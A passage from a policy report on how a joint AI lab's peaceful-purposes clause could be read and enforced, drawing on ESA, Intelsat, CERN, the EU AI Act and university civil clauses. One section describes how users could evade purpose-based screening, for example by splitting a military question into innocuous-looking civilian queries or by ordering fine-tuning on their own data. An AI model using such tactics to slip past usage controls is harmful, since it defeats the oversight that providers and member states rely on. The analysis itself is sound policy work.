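
Kennet raised the issue again in 1998, arguing that if surveillance satellites were peaceful, ESA could help to develop them, and if they were not, the American and Russian ones seemed to breach the Outer Space Treaty. According to Hansard (1998), the defence minister Lord Gilbert replied that the treaty's first article did not confine the use of space to non-military activities. He added that if ESA's members thought it appropriate, there "would appear to be no barrier" to the agency discussing a part in such programmes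 with the countries concerned.

This position was looser than ESA's, but Gilbert spoke only of talks. He added that any participation had to stay within the convention but did not say what the convention allowed. A year later, Kennet was still telling the House that "the agency does not cover the military side" (Hansard, 1999).

### The change between 2001 and 2003

In November 2001 Romano Prodi, then president of the European Commission, called for the European Union and ESA to pay more attention to security. Sacchi (2024), writing for Finabel, a cooperation body of European armies, describes ESA's response using a 2002 page from the agency's website. Antonio Rodotà, ESA's director general, was willing to examine how space technology could serve the Union's foreign and security policy, but he excluded involvement in any military programme because ESA's convention ruled out military activity.

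Sacchi quotes a very different statement from the same page. Jean-Pol Poncelet, a former Belgian defence minister, said that the phrase "no longer has the meaning intended at the time by the founders" during the Cold War. He said that for "us today" it "basically comes down to 'non-aggressive'", and that peaceful purposes could include security purposes.

The 2003 study shows that the view allowing defence work was winning. Its researchers wrote that the clause had "traditionally" hindered explicitly security-related work at ESA, and they blamed a "restrictive interpretation". They reported that ESA had recently re-examined its convention and concluded that the text did not legally prevent defence and security programmes. The agency had also set up a security clearance system.

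Much of the study's argument is about money. A second European space agency for defence would duplicate staff and test centres, so the researchers preferred to let ESA do defence work too and suggested a security and defence authority inside it. They expected defence satellites to remain national property for at least another 15 years. Because they advocated the change, they had a reason to make the old restriction look outdated, but little reason to invent it.

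### From Galileo to reconnaissance satellites

ESA had already faced this question in practice with Galileo, the European satellite navigation system. The European Union and ESA started Galileo in 1999 as an essentially civilian programme, although satellite navigation is also useful to armies. Defence ministries were reluctant to support it. Galileo still gained a restricted signal, the Public Regulated Service, which Aschbacher says ESA's members requested "precisely for use by defence and government services".

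Copernicus, the Union's Earth observation programme, followed a similar path. Ferrazzani (2016), in *The European Space Agency as a European Institution*, writes that Copernicus was originally designed mainly for environmental and security applications, and its users are still mainly civilian. Ferrazzani also says that Article II should be interpreted with due regard to the United Nations Charter, the Outer Space Treaty and customary law, but doesn't say which of the two readings this leads to.

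The Union became an important source of money as well as a partner, paying 23.4 per cent of ESA's €7.8 billion budget by 2024, and its agenda increasingly included security. Sacchi explains that in those years ESA described its role as "defence for space" rather than "space for defence". It would protect satellites, including those that armies relied on, from jamming and cyberattacks, but would not support particular military activities from orbit.

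European Resilience from Space, the programme that ESA's members took up in 2025, does not fit that formula. In June, according to ESA (2025), the Council passed a resolution letting the agency prepare the programme for "resilience and security purposes". In *ESA Director General address, Brussels 28 October*, Aschbacher put intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance first in his list of what it should provide. New satellites would fill the gaps between national ones, so that users could see a place again within 30 minutes. Governments would keep control of their own satellites and share spare capacity. The first new launches could come in 2028.

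European Spaceflight's *ESA Proposes €1B Budget to Align European Space Capabilities for Defence* put the Earth observation part at €750 million and the navigation part at €250 million. ESA would eventually hand the system over to an operator that nobody had yet chosen. Aschbacher told Euractiv that the network was for "a new group of users, that means security and defence users" (Posaner, 2025, *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan*).

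Ministers meeting in Bremen on 26 and 27 November pledged €22.3 billion for all ESA programmes, 31 per cent more than in 2022 (Aschbacher, 2025, *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting*). Governments offered €166.63 million for the Earth observation part of the resilience programme, more than the €100 million sought, according to Parsonson in *What does “exclusively peaceful” really mean?*. Both sums are far below October's €750 million, so the €100 million probably covered only a first stage. Human and robotic exploration, which has little military use, drew just over €2.9 billion of the €3.7 billion that ESA had initially projected.

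On 30 January 2026 ESA named Laurent Jaffart to run a new Resilience, Navigation and Connectivity Directorate. In its announcement, ESA linked the directorate's work to the "security and defence priorities" of the members and the European Union, and said it would comply with the convention.

### Has ESA's reading been consistent?

Aschbacher told Euractiv that the programme "does not need a change in our convention", because the members had discussed the matter at length the year before and interpreted "peaceful purposes" to cover defence. In the Brussels speech he said no new legal or international agreements were required.

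ESA went further in a statement that Parsonson published in March 2026. It said that the agency and its members had "consistently" interpreted "exclusively peaceful" in accordance with international law, including the UN Charter and the Outer Space Treaty. On this interpretation, the phrase prohibits "aggressive activities that threaten or breach the peace". ESA argued that because international law does not prohibit dual-use work as such, the convention does not stop the agency from developing security and defence technologies.

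The record contradicts the claim for the years before about 2003. Rodotà said in 2001 that the convention ruled out military activity. Poncelet defended the new meaning by arguing that the meaning had changed. The study that ESA commissioned described a restrictive interpretation and a recent re-examination. Sarah Madden, a space lawyer whom Parsonson quotes in support of ESA's position, says that the agency stayed out of security and defence in its early years and has used the broader reading for at least the last 20 years. Posaner reports that even Aschbacher described defence as a once "forbidden" subject at the agency.

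ESA has probably always respected international law, whichever reading it used, and in that sense the word "consistently" may be accurate. But a strictly civilian agency would respect international law too, so this does not show that ESA always allowed defence work. It also does not follow that the convention permits whatever international law permits, because the members were free to set a stricter limit for their own agency.

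If treaty members can settle the meaning of a phrase through later practice, ESA could justify defence work just as well by acknowledging that its reading changed around 2003 as by claiming that it never changed. But acknowledging the change would raise the question of who had agreed to it.

### How the meaning moved without an amendment

The convention sets different voting rules for different Council decisions, which made it much easier to start defence programmes than to rewrite Article II.

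| What a government wants to do | What the ESA Convention requires |
| --- | --- |
| Start an optional programme | Approval by a majority of all members |
| Stay out of an optional programme | A formal declaration that it is not interested |
| Change the rules for exporting ESA technology | Approval by two-thirds of all members |
| Change the words of Article II | Acceptance by every member |
| Challenge a reading of Article II | A request for arbitration by one party, if the Council cannot settle the dispute |
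| Leave ESA | Notice to the French government, with effect at the end of the next financial year |

Twelve of ESA's 23 members are enough to accept an optional programme, but a single government can block an amendment to the convention. Members have amended the convention's annexes several times, but none of the amendments up to 2009 listed in ESA's consolidated text changes the articles themselves.

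European Resilience from Space shows how the process works. Some members asked for a defence-related programme, the director general prepared one with the Council's authorisation, and the members' ministers then received the proposal. Members that wanted the programme pledged money. The others could decline, and a state outside a programme has no vote on matters that concern only that programme. None of these steps requires a vote on what "peaceful" means. Each programme that goes ahead also makes the next one easier to justify, and in the Brussels speech Aschbacher said that ESA already had "the precedent" it needed.

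He told Euractiv that governments' request for him to propose a programme was the "best proof" that they accepted the interpretation. Treaty law lets the parties decide together what their own words mean, so the request can support the interpretation even though the argument sounds circular.

The usual authority for interpreting a treaty in light of later practice is Article 31(3)(b) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It requires interpreters to take account of practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties" on the treaty's meaning. The Vienna Convention took effect in 1980, after the Outer Space Treaty and the ESA Convention were signed, and does not apply retroactively. Freeland notes that the International Court of Justice has nevertheless applied the same rules to older treaties as customary law.

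Freeland raises the argument about the Outer Space Treaty and doubts that it would persuade a court. The argument is stronger for ESA, whose members are far fewer, meet regularly and pay for the practice in question. If Aschbacher is right that all 23 members have agreed, the legal case is good.

However, the rule refers to the agreement of the parties, not of a majority, so a programme that 12 governments approved while others objected would be poor evidence of agreement. A government that tells the Council the programme breaches Article II has put its objection on record. One that declines to pay without objecting may doubt the programme's legality or just have other priorities, but after twenty years a lawyer could fairly count its silence as consent.

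### The members that joined under the older reading

Sweden and Switzerland ratified the convention in 1976, Ireland in 1980, Austria in 1986 and Finland in 1995, according to ESA. All five were outside military alliances at the time, and all ratified before Rodotà said that the convention excluded military activity. In those years, a government could reasonably have promised its parliament that ESA would be a civilian agency.

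All members must accept an amendment, so any one of these states could have blocked a proposal to add "including defence" to Article II. But the members' understanding of the article changed through programmes and budgets while its wording stayed the same, so the amendment procedure never began and these states had no opportunity to use their veto.

ESA's members can answer that no government was forced to accept the change. A reluctant government can decline to join or fund any defence programme, though it must still contribute to the agency's fixed common costs, which pay for some of the organisation behind such programmes. It can also take a dispute to arbitration without the other side's consent, and the three arbitrators' ruling would be final and binding. Neither Parsonson nor Sacchi mentions a member that sought arbitration. Sweden and Finland have since joined NATO, so any objection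 they had has probably gone, but Austria, Ireland and Switzerland are still neutral.

The founders of a joint lab would find the optional programmes the hardest part of this history to copy. Ireland can decline to pay for reconnaissance satellites because they are separate objects with a separate budget. The shared model is a single product, and each member will have paid for its training before any defence ministry asks to use it. A neutral member could refuse to fund a military version, but that version would still start from weights its taxpayers had helped pay for.

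The meaning of a joint lab's peaceful-purposes clause could also change much faster. ESA had existed for a quarter of a century before it revised its reading, and another 22 years passed before it proposed a reconnaissance network. A joint lab would not have that long. Its council's response to the first request for military use would be the first practice under the clause, and lawyers would cite it afterwards.

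The founders could write one of the two readings into the text. They could also require the same consent for any decision on the meaning of "peaceful" as for an amendment, so that a majority could not change it through a series of budgets. But such a rule would let one government hold all the others to a meaning chosen decades earlier, and ESA's members changed their reading partly because their security situation had changed. Auckenthaler's argument about constitutions was directed against that result.

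The founders could also copy ESA's arbitration article, which would let a single member challenge the majority's reading. The article would help most if the lab had to withhold the weights from the ministry until the arbitrators ruled.

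## Which uses of an AI model count as military or intelligence use

Even if the founders agree on what "peaceful" means, the joint lab's staff still have to decide which requests the clause covers. The defence ministry that wants the model for network security, intercepted messages and operational planning also runs hospitals, pays pensions and buys food. Because the shared model is dual-use from the start, the founders need a test that separates military and intelligence uses from civilian ones.

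The parties could choose a user test, which counts any use requested by a defence or intelligence body as military or intelligence use. They could choose a purpose test, which counts any use whose output serves a military or intelligence activity, whoever requests it. Or they could choose a product test, which counts a use only if the lab builds, adapts or runs something specially for the military or an intelligence service.

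ITER has a purpose test, since its members promise to use the project's technology for peaceful purposes. CERN turns away institutes that work on missiles, which is closer to a test of who the user is.

### Intelsat and the product test

The best example of a product test comes from Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought would model an AI project. Its founding text, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1971), separates public telecommunications services from specialised ones. Public services are those that anyone can use, such as telephone, telex, data and television links, and leased circuits for any of these. Specialised services are all the others, such as radio navigation, weather observation and space research.

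Article III let customers use Intelsat's satellites for specialised services "other than for military purposes", and the same limit applied if Intelsat supplied a separate satellite for a specialised service. The provisions on public services contained no such limit, so an air force could telephone its overseas bases through Intelsat, but Intelsat could not provide it with a navigation signal for its bombers.

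Intelsat applied a product test first and had to consider military purposes only if a customer asked for a specialised service, which most never did. Gantt reports that public services made up most of the traffic and carried military messages. The transmission technology made government and private messages practically indistinguishable. Eutelsat, Intelsat's European counterpart, adopted much the same arrangement.

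Gantt takes the arrangement as evidence for the non-aggressive reading of "peaceful", because governments that excluded military purposes in one place presumably did not mean to exclude them everywhere. The inference about their intention seems right, but it doesn't depend on the non-aggressive reading. The agreement has no peaceful-purposes clause, only a preamble that mentions world peace and a duty to act consistently with it, so an army could lease a telephone circuit without anyone asking whether its campaign was defensive.

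The American armed forces had a financial reason to use ordinary commercial service. In *An Analysis of the Feasibility of Increased Dependence on Commercial Communications Satellites*, a technical note from a Pentagon engineering centre, LaVean (1975) reports that the Defense Communications Agency leased nearly 200 long-distance satellite links from commercial companies, but doesn't specify how many ran through Intelsat. LaVean estimated that a well-managed programme of this kind could save more than $100 million a year compared with the existing ground network.

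The Pentagon could not get secret transmission, protection against jamming and physical attack, access from remote places or control of the system commercially. Some messages clearly needed these features and some clearly didn't, but LaVean found a "large gray area" of needs that either a military or a commercial system could meet. He thought that nobody could divide it conclusively without "very arbitrary rules". Intelsat's agreement avoided that problem by leaving the gray area to the ordinary service.

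Armies could get the special features from separate satellites, because the agreement did not apply to satellites "solely for national security purposes". The United States had its own military system in orbit before the agreement took effect. Like ITER's exception for independent technology, this exemption helped only members that could afford their own systems.

The agreement also required the Assembly of Parties, in which the member states sat, to authorise specialised uses at the planning stage. If a project needed a separate satellite or costly changes to an existing one, the Assembly had to authorise it before Intelsat began to buy anything. A joint lab could adopt the same rule. Its ordinary service would be the hosted model that every user reaches on the same terms. Specialised uses would include training a version on military data, setting up a separate installation for classified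 material, and removing refusals for one customer.

### Seven uses under the three tests

The table applies the tests to seven uses. It assumes hosted access, and "yes" means that the use counts as military or intelligence use.

| Use | User test | Purpose test | Product test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A defence ministry translates documents | Yes | Depends on the document | No |
| An army plans deliveries of fuel and spare parts | Yes | Yes, unless it is for something like disaster relief | No, unless the lab connects the model to the army's supply system |
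| An intelligence service summarises intercepted messages | Yes | Yes | No, unless the lab sets up a separate secure installation |
| Engineers look for flaws in software | Depends on who employs them | Depends on whether they mean to repair the flaws or exploit them | No, unless the lab builds a tool for a military customer |
| Officers play out a war game | Yes, but not if a university runs the same game | Yes for planning, unclear for teaching | No, unless the lab trains a version for it |
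| Staff officers ask which targets to strike | Yes | Yes | No, unless the lab adapts the model for targeting |
| A private company designs a missile | No, unless the clause names contractors | Yes | No, unless the lab helps |

The user test is too broad because it covers routine work such as writing a pension letter, reading a scan in a military hospital or planning an army's delivery of tents after an earthquake. In *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) argue that a "CERN for AI" would probably have little influence on military AI, but they see room for cooperation on disaster relief and the protection of civilians. In many countries soldiers do much of that work, and a strict user test would bar them from using the model for it.

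The user test is also too narrow for weapons design, the most military item in the table, because private companies design many of the world's weapons. The purpose test gives the answers most people would expect for missiles, targets and intercepted messages.

A test based on the user's intention is weakest when the model is used to find software flaws. A ministry that searches its own networks gets a list of weaknesses in software that often runs on other countries' networks too. Its engineers may intend only to repair the flaws, but another department may later see a use for the list. In that case, the lab would have had to judge an intention that the ministry had not yet formed when it made the request.

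Under the product test, almost everything in the table is allowed on the ordinary service, including the request for targets. A parliament that approved money for science and health would be unhappy with that. The lab could solve part of the problem with rules for all users, for example by training the model to refuse every request to pick people to attack or to design a warhead. The lab wouldn't need to know who is asking, but such a rule would also block the historian and the game designer, and it wouldn't cover logistics or translation.

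### How members could get around each test

A member could get around the user test by sending its request through someone else. The science ministry could open an account and share it, or the army could hire a consultancy. A government could also move a unit from one ministry to another. Some bodies already have both civilian and military or intelligence roles. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises hospitals and companies on protecting their networks, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. If the founders extended the test to anyone who acts for a defence body, the lab would have to find out whom each consultant was working for, and would again have to judge purposes.

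A user can get around the purpose test by giving a false purpose, or by asking questions that don't reveal the real one. A planner who wants to close an enemy port could ask separately about its cranes, its tides, its rail connections and the usual time for repairing a lock gate, and each question could come from a shipping company. Outputs produced for a civilian purpose can also be passed to the military, such as when a trade ministry shares a translation with the general staff.

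The purpose test also takes a lot of work to apply. If 5,000 people at the defence ministry each sent the model 20 requests a day, the lab's staff would have to read 100,000 requests a day from that ministry alone to judge their purposes properly. An intelligence service would be unlikely to show its intercepted messages to staff from nine other countries.

A member could get around the product test by requesting a military feature under a general description. For example, crop forecasters and air forces both benefit from a model that reads satellite images better, so a member that wanted this for its air force could propose it to the lab's council as an improvement for everyone. The lab would then build it openly, with the members' shared funds, as part of its ordinary service.

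A bigger gap would open if the lab let users order further training on their own examples. The ministry could upload labelled pictures of tanks, and the lab's computers would produce a military model without any engineer at the lab doing anything special. The founders could close the gap by treating every model trained on a user's own data as special work. The lab would then also have to review the hospitals' versions, but there would be far fewer of these than requests.

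If the lab gives members copies of the weights on equal terms, the product test becomes almost useless, because members can do all the specialized work outside the lab.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving research institutions a veto over harmful uses of their AI work. The veto would depend on purpose, but would apply early, as the product test does. A committee could stop a transfer or deployment that met a threshold set in advance, such as "credible military integration". One advantage is that the committee would apply the threshold when a model is about to be transferred or deployed, rather than to every question a user types. But it would still have to decide what counts as "credible", which is much the same judgement that the lab's staff would face under a purpose test.

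### Intelligence use

The CERN, ESA and ITER clauses do not mention intelligence. CERN is barred from work for "military requirements", but many intelligence services are not military. Germany's foreign intelligence service reports to the Chancellery, and Britain's MI6 answers to the foreign secretary. If either asked a joint lab with CERN's wording for help with intercepted telephone calls, it could truthfully say that no army was involved.

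A clause that uses the word "peaceful" is not much clearer. States have generally accepted reconnaissance from space as compatible with the peaceful use of space. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", which included spy satellites. These satellites helped each side check that the other was complying, so there was a good argument that they served peace.

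A member could make the same argument for summarising intercepted messages, since reading about an attack in advance may help to prevent it. The analogy with satellites is imperfect because they pass over other countries through space that no state owns, while collecting messages often means breaking into a network on another state's territory, which is a crime under that state's law. Space law also developed around satellites that each country had paid for itself, whereas a member of a joint lab might use the shared model to read the messages of another member that had helped to pay for it.

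The founders should therefore name intelligence in the clause if they want to restrict it. They would also have to define it, because other officials do similar work. Police officers listen to suspects' calls, tax inspectors search bank records, and embassies summarise local newspapers for their ministers. The simplest solution would be to list the agencies covered, but some governments are reluctant to name all their services, and an embassy's summary can be as useful as a spy's report. A test based on purpose would have to separate espionage from police work, and in counter-terrorism the two often involve the same people and messages.

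### Intelligence value without a military request

All three tests assume that a military or intelligence body wants something from the model, but civilian research can produce results that such a body would value even if it never asked for them.

In July 2026 the American AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving that a message or software update comes from its stated sender). Researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research centre CWI helped develop HAWK, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). NIST, the US standards agency, was considering HAWK as a standard that would resist attacks by future quantum computers.

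Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher had several copies of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model work together on HAWK, a cryptographic scheme. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management. HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited and that shortens the search for the secret key. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of finding the key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

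The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Human experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the competition on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Anthropic's account mentions no request from a military or intelligence body and describes the work as part of the normal testing of a proposed standard. The same work by a joint lab would have passed all three tests, because the user was a civilian researcher, the purpose was to make communications safer, and nobody had built a special model for a military customer.

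HAWK was not in use, so the attack did not let intelligence services read or forge anything. Its value to them lay more in showing that a model could do such work quickly and cheaply. The same project also improved an attack on a version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data, weakened to seven of its ten rounds, but the attack was still far from practical. Anthropic shared advance copies of its findings with the US government and asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw that immediately affected systems in use.

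The New York Times reported on 3 December that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency wanted them to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with it. The Financial Times attributed the agency's alarm to unpublished results rather than to Anthropic's papers.

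*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken commonly used encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. American officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused. On 7 December, *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026), citing Reuters, still described the limits as under consideration by the agency. The agency had not publicly confirmed the request when Faisal wrote, so its exact terms remain uncertain, but according to all the reports, the agency took a close interest in what civilian mathematicians and their models were finding.

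A joint lab would face a harder version of this problem, because several of its members would have signals intelligence agencies. If the host country's agency asked for a small team that reported to it and the lab agreed, that country would learn early of weaknesses in everyone's communications, including those of the other nine members, even if the agency never used the model. If the lab refused and published everything, as a CERN-style duty to publish might require, every intelligence service and criminal group would learn of the flaws at once.

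The veto that Sahoo and colleagues propose would help with only part of this. It does not restrict inquiry or publication, so it would not have stopped the HAWK research, but it might cover a decision to give unpublished findings to one agency. Whichever test the founders choose, they would need a separate rule for dangerous discoveries. It could require the lab to first tell those who can repair the affected system, and then tell all the members at the same time.

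### The exclusions in two recent laws

European lawmakers recently had to draw a similar line for the opposite purpose, to exempt military AI from their rules.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, bases its military exemption on a system's purpose. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of the type of organisation selling or using them. A private company's targeting system is therefore outside the Act, but a defence ministry is not exempt simply because it is a defence ministry.

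According to its preamble, the Act covers systems sold for both civilian and military purposes, and military systems later used for civilian or police work. If an army uses a civilian product, such as a translation program, only for defence, that use is exempt, though the Act can still cover other uses of the same program.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence entirely. It also lets each state choose not to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", provided that the activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's democratic institutions. "Related to" is much looser than the EU's "exclusively", and the state will normally be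 the first to judge what its interests are.

The convention is the more useful model for intelligence because it names national security separately from defence and attaches conditions to it. But neither text defines national security, so a joint lab that borrowed the term would also face the dispute over what it covers.

A developer or ministry also gains under the AI Act by calling a use military, because the Act then doesn't apply, whereas the ministry gains under a peaceful-purposes clause by calling the same use civilian. The founders could provide that any use for which a member claims the AI Act's military or national security exemption counts as military or intelligence use at the lab, so that a ministry would have to classify the use the same way under both. This rule would work only for members in the EU or in countries with a similar law, and only if the lab learned of the claim.

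### The test that needs the fewest judgements

The purpose test requires a judgement about every request, or at least every project. The user test requires only one per organisation, but this becomes harder to manage when the lab has to include contractors, universities and mixed agencies that work for defence ministries some of the time.

The product test requires the fewest decisions, because the lab has to decide only when someone asks it to do special work. The lab already knows about such work because it involves the lab's own staff, budget and computers. For these few requests, a user test would be easier to apply than the purpose test that Intelsat used. The lab would refuse the work, or send it to the council, whenever the customer was a defence or intelligence body or was acting for one.

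In exchange, the founders would have to accept a great deal of military use. Armies could use the ordinary service to translate, plan deliveries, play war games and look for software flaws, and intelligence analysts could summarise any messages they were willing to upload. Officers could ask about targets unless the lab refused such requests from everyone. In the ten-state example, the defence ministry could use the model for its network searches and some of its operational planning without asking the other members. It would need their consent for a secure installation to handle its intercepted radio traffic, which it would not want to send through shared computers.

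## Banning military use of the shared model

Under the product test, an army could use the lab's ordinary service much as a hospital does. Founders who find that unacceptable can ban members from using the shared model, or any model derived from it, for military or intelligence purposes, and from letting others do so on their behalf. The defence ministry in the ten-state example could then not use the model for network searches, intercepted radio traffic or operational planning.

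This wording binds the members, as ITER's does, and covers derived models and intelligence, which the older clauses leave out. It avoids the word "peaceful" because ESA's members came to read it as allowing defence work.

In practice, the lab would deny its service to defence ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies, and forbid everyone else from using it to work for them. Like any rule based on who the user is, this would also block routine work. The founders could explicitly exempt hospitals, pensions and disaster relief, and the list of exemptions would probably grow.

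### Reasons for a ban

Governments that distrust each other can share a laboratory more easily if neither side's army would benefit from it. John Ellis, in the collection by Altmann and colleagues, thinks CERN's refusal of military work played a key part in making it a world centre. He lists research teams there from India and Pakistan, Israel and Palestine, Iran and the United States, and until recently Russia and Ukraine. A joint lab that hoped to admit rivals such as Greece and Turkey would want the same reputation for refusing military work.

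CERN provides only limited evidence that a ban on military work reassures rivals. The laboratory banned such work, but its subject was also of little direct use to armies, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. An AI model is useful to every army, so a joint lab's ban would have to reassure rivals on its own.

CERN's ban on military work also did not keep rival countries cooperating once a war started. At the end of 2023 its Council decided not to renew cooperation agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes, which expired in 2024. In 1993 CERN had shut out Serbia and Montenegro to carry out a UN Security Council decision. In both cases the members were responding to a war, and nobody had to show that the excluded scientists had done military work.

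Foreign partners also contribute money. Russia paid about 27 per cent of the construction costs of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser operated by the German physics laboratory DESY in Hamburg. Alexander Glazov, a DESY physicist who wrote another chapter of the collection, argues that foreign partners would be very unlikely to do so again if DESY took up military research.

Glazov also thinks a ban helps a laboratory keep its staff, because many physicists chose fundamental research for its non-military character and would have to leave or work against their beliefs if DESY changed its rule. Some AI researchers feel the same way. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. A joint lab would struggle to match the salaries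 of the large AI companies, so a civilian mission might be one of its better ways to attract staff. But a ban would also put off engineers who want to work on defence, and since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine there are probably more of them in Europe than in 2018.

A ban may make the lab a less likely target. Under the laws of war, an attacker may strike an object that makes an effective contribution to military action if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A data centre used to plan an army's deliveries could meet that description, while one used to read hospital scans should not. Glazov raises this danger for DESY, which is in the middle of Hamburg, and adds that military work would attract hackers. He also expects attackers to target individual employees for the devices they use to log in.

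The argument that a ban would make the lab less of a target for bombing seems sound, provided that the enemy believes the ban. The argument that it would make the lab less of a target for hackers is weaker for an AI lab. A foreign intelligence service would want to steal the shared model whatever its founding text allowed, because the clause would not bind the thief, who could use the weights for anything.

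Supporters also hope that a ban would slow an arms race. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage suggests that a well-designed civilian project could reduce the need for costly military AI. As the joint project grew, each rival's military AI would become a smaller share of the world's AI capacity and so pose less of a threat. This only works if the project is far ahead of everyone else and the main rivals have joined it. Brundage concedes that trust between the United States and China is very low or absent. A lab of ten middle-sized states would meet neither condition, but its ban could still give a neighbouring country less reason to treat each new version of the shared model as part of a military build-up.

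### Objections and replies

A state with a strong army may refuse to sign, or may sign and withhold its best work from the joint project. One response is an exception like ITER's for independently developed technology. France could then join and still give its army a model it had developed on its own.

Over time, French defence money would go to the national model and engineers would follow it, so the French government would have less reason to care whether the joint model was any good. Members without a national AI developer would have paid for the shared model and still have to buy something else for their armies.

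Another objection is that a ban rules out defensive uses as well as offensive ones. Beate Heinemann, who chairs DESY's directorate, told CERN Courier (*Charting DESY's future*, 2025) that she prefers to work on "shields, not swords", but added that it is never that simple. The ministry's request to search its own networks for security holes seems defensive.

Supporters of a ban can reply that civilian agencies could do much of this work. If a civilian cybersecurity office uses the shared model to find and fix a flaw in a common operating system, the army's computers get the same update. This approach covers ordinary software but not the code that runs a warship or a radar, which no civilian office sees.

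The reply also depends on how a government has organised its offices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, so a strict ban would exclude the office that should do the civilian work. The founders would have to name the centre as an exception, and Britain would have to keep the centre's account separate from the rest of GCHQ.

The argument for allowing defensive use is strongest when a member is invaded. The founders could let a member suspend the ban while it is under armed attack. But an army can't build a logistics or targeting system, test it and learn to trust it in the first week of a war. Members would want to prepare in peacetime, which the ban forbids. Without a suspension clause, an invaded government would probably break the ban anyway, and few other members would blame it.

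In 2026, opponents of the University of Kassel's civilian-only rule argued that no one can still tell civilian from military work. Stefan Stache, a member of the university's senate, replied in Zivile Uni Kassel's press release *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026) that civilian goods have always had military uses. He said that research should be judged by its purpose, which people can identify perfectly well.

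Stache's reply works for a research project, because researchers begin with a purpose, but it works less well for a general-purpose model, which the lab trains for thousands of purposes at once. The ban therefore has to cover who uses the model and what they do with it, so the lab faces all the difficulties of the user test and the purpose test.

### What happened to civil clauses

A ban on military use is easy to keep until someone wants that use. Universities and research institutes have tested this for decades with civil clauses, which are commitments to do only civilian research. Brosius, Ossenkopf-Okada and Scheffran (2026), in *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung*, count about 70 of these clauses in Germany. They want universities to keep them, as do Altmann and colleagues, whose collection is the fullest account of civil clauses. Both groups therefore have a reason to stress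 threats to the clauses, and they report their critics' arguments second-hand.

The Allied occupiers banned military research at the Technical University of Berlin, whose predecessor had worked on the V2 rocket, when it reopened in 1946. The university lost little by this at the time, because the Allies were not going to let Germans develop weapons anyway. Pressure on the ban came later, when governments began to offer money for military research or to demand such research.

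The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared in 1950 that they would never do research for war, and repeated the pledge in 1967. In 2015 the defence ministry began funding university research directly for the first time, through a programme for projects that might lead to military equipment. After a long argument among academics, the Council reaffirmed its pledge in 2017. It criticised the government's intervention in research under the programme and asked for more money for civilian work instead.

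This is the best evidence that a ban can last, because the scientists' representatives kept to their position after the money became available. However, the Council doesn't run the universities, and any that wanted a grant could still apply. The Council could keep to its position partly because others would have to turn down the money.

In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, the rule came from the regional government, whose regulations effectively ruled out public money for military research at civilian institutions from the 1990s. In 2018 a minister, Philippe Muyters, issued guidelines that allowed such funding as long as it did not support the development of offensive weapons. The government has since loosened the rules further. Many critics of a ban would choose an exception for defence, as Flanders did at first, but there the exception did not hold as a limit for long.

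Bavaria, by contrast, passed a law in 2024 that pushes its universities to cooperate with the army and bans civil clauses.

In July 2026, the University of Kassel's senate considered replacing a clause that committed research and teaching to exclusively civilian purposes and peaceful aims. The proposed replacement, printed in Universität Kassel's *publik* (2026), would commit the university to preserving peace, avoiding war and strengthening democracy. It would also ask researchers to be aware of how hard it is to separate civilian from potentially military uses, and promise them an orderly procedure for support. After almost four hours of debate, the senate postponed the decision and asked the university's leadership to hold discussions within the university first.

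In a student ballot, 82 per cent voted to keep Universität Kassel's old peaceful-purposes clause, and hundreds of employees, nearly 50 of them professors, signed a petition to keep and strengthen it. In early November, the senate still voted to change it, according to dpa-AFX's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026). The university's podcast episode *Zivilklausel*, from the following week, features a senator who defends the decision and asks critics not to question the senate's legitimacy.

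According to Zivile Uni Kassel, the staff campaign against the change, the new draft dropped the explicit reference to civilian purposes, which made cooperation with arms companies possible. The draft kept the commitment to peace, much as ESA's convention kept the word "peaceful". A ban on military use of the shared model would be safer if it used the word "military", because a government can't easily claim that its army's use of the model is not military.

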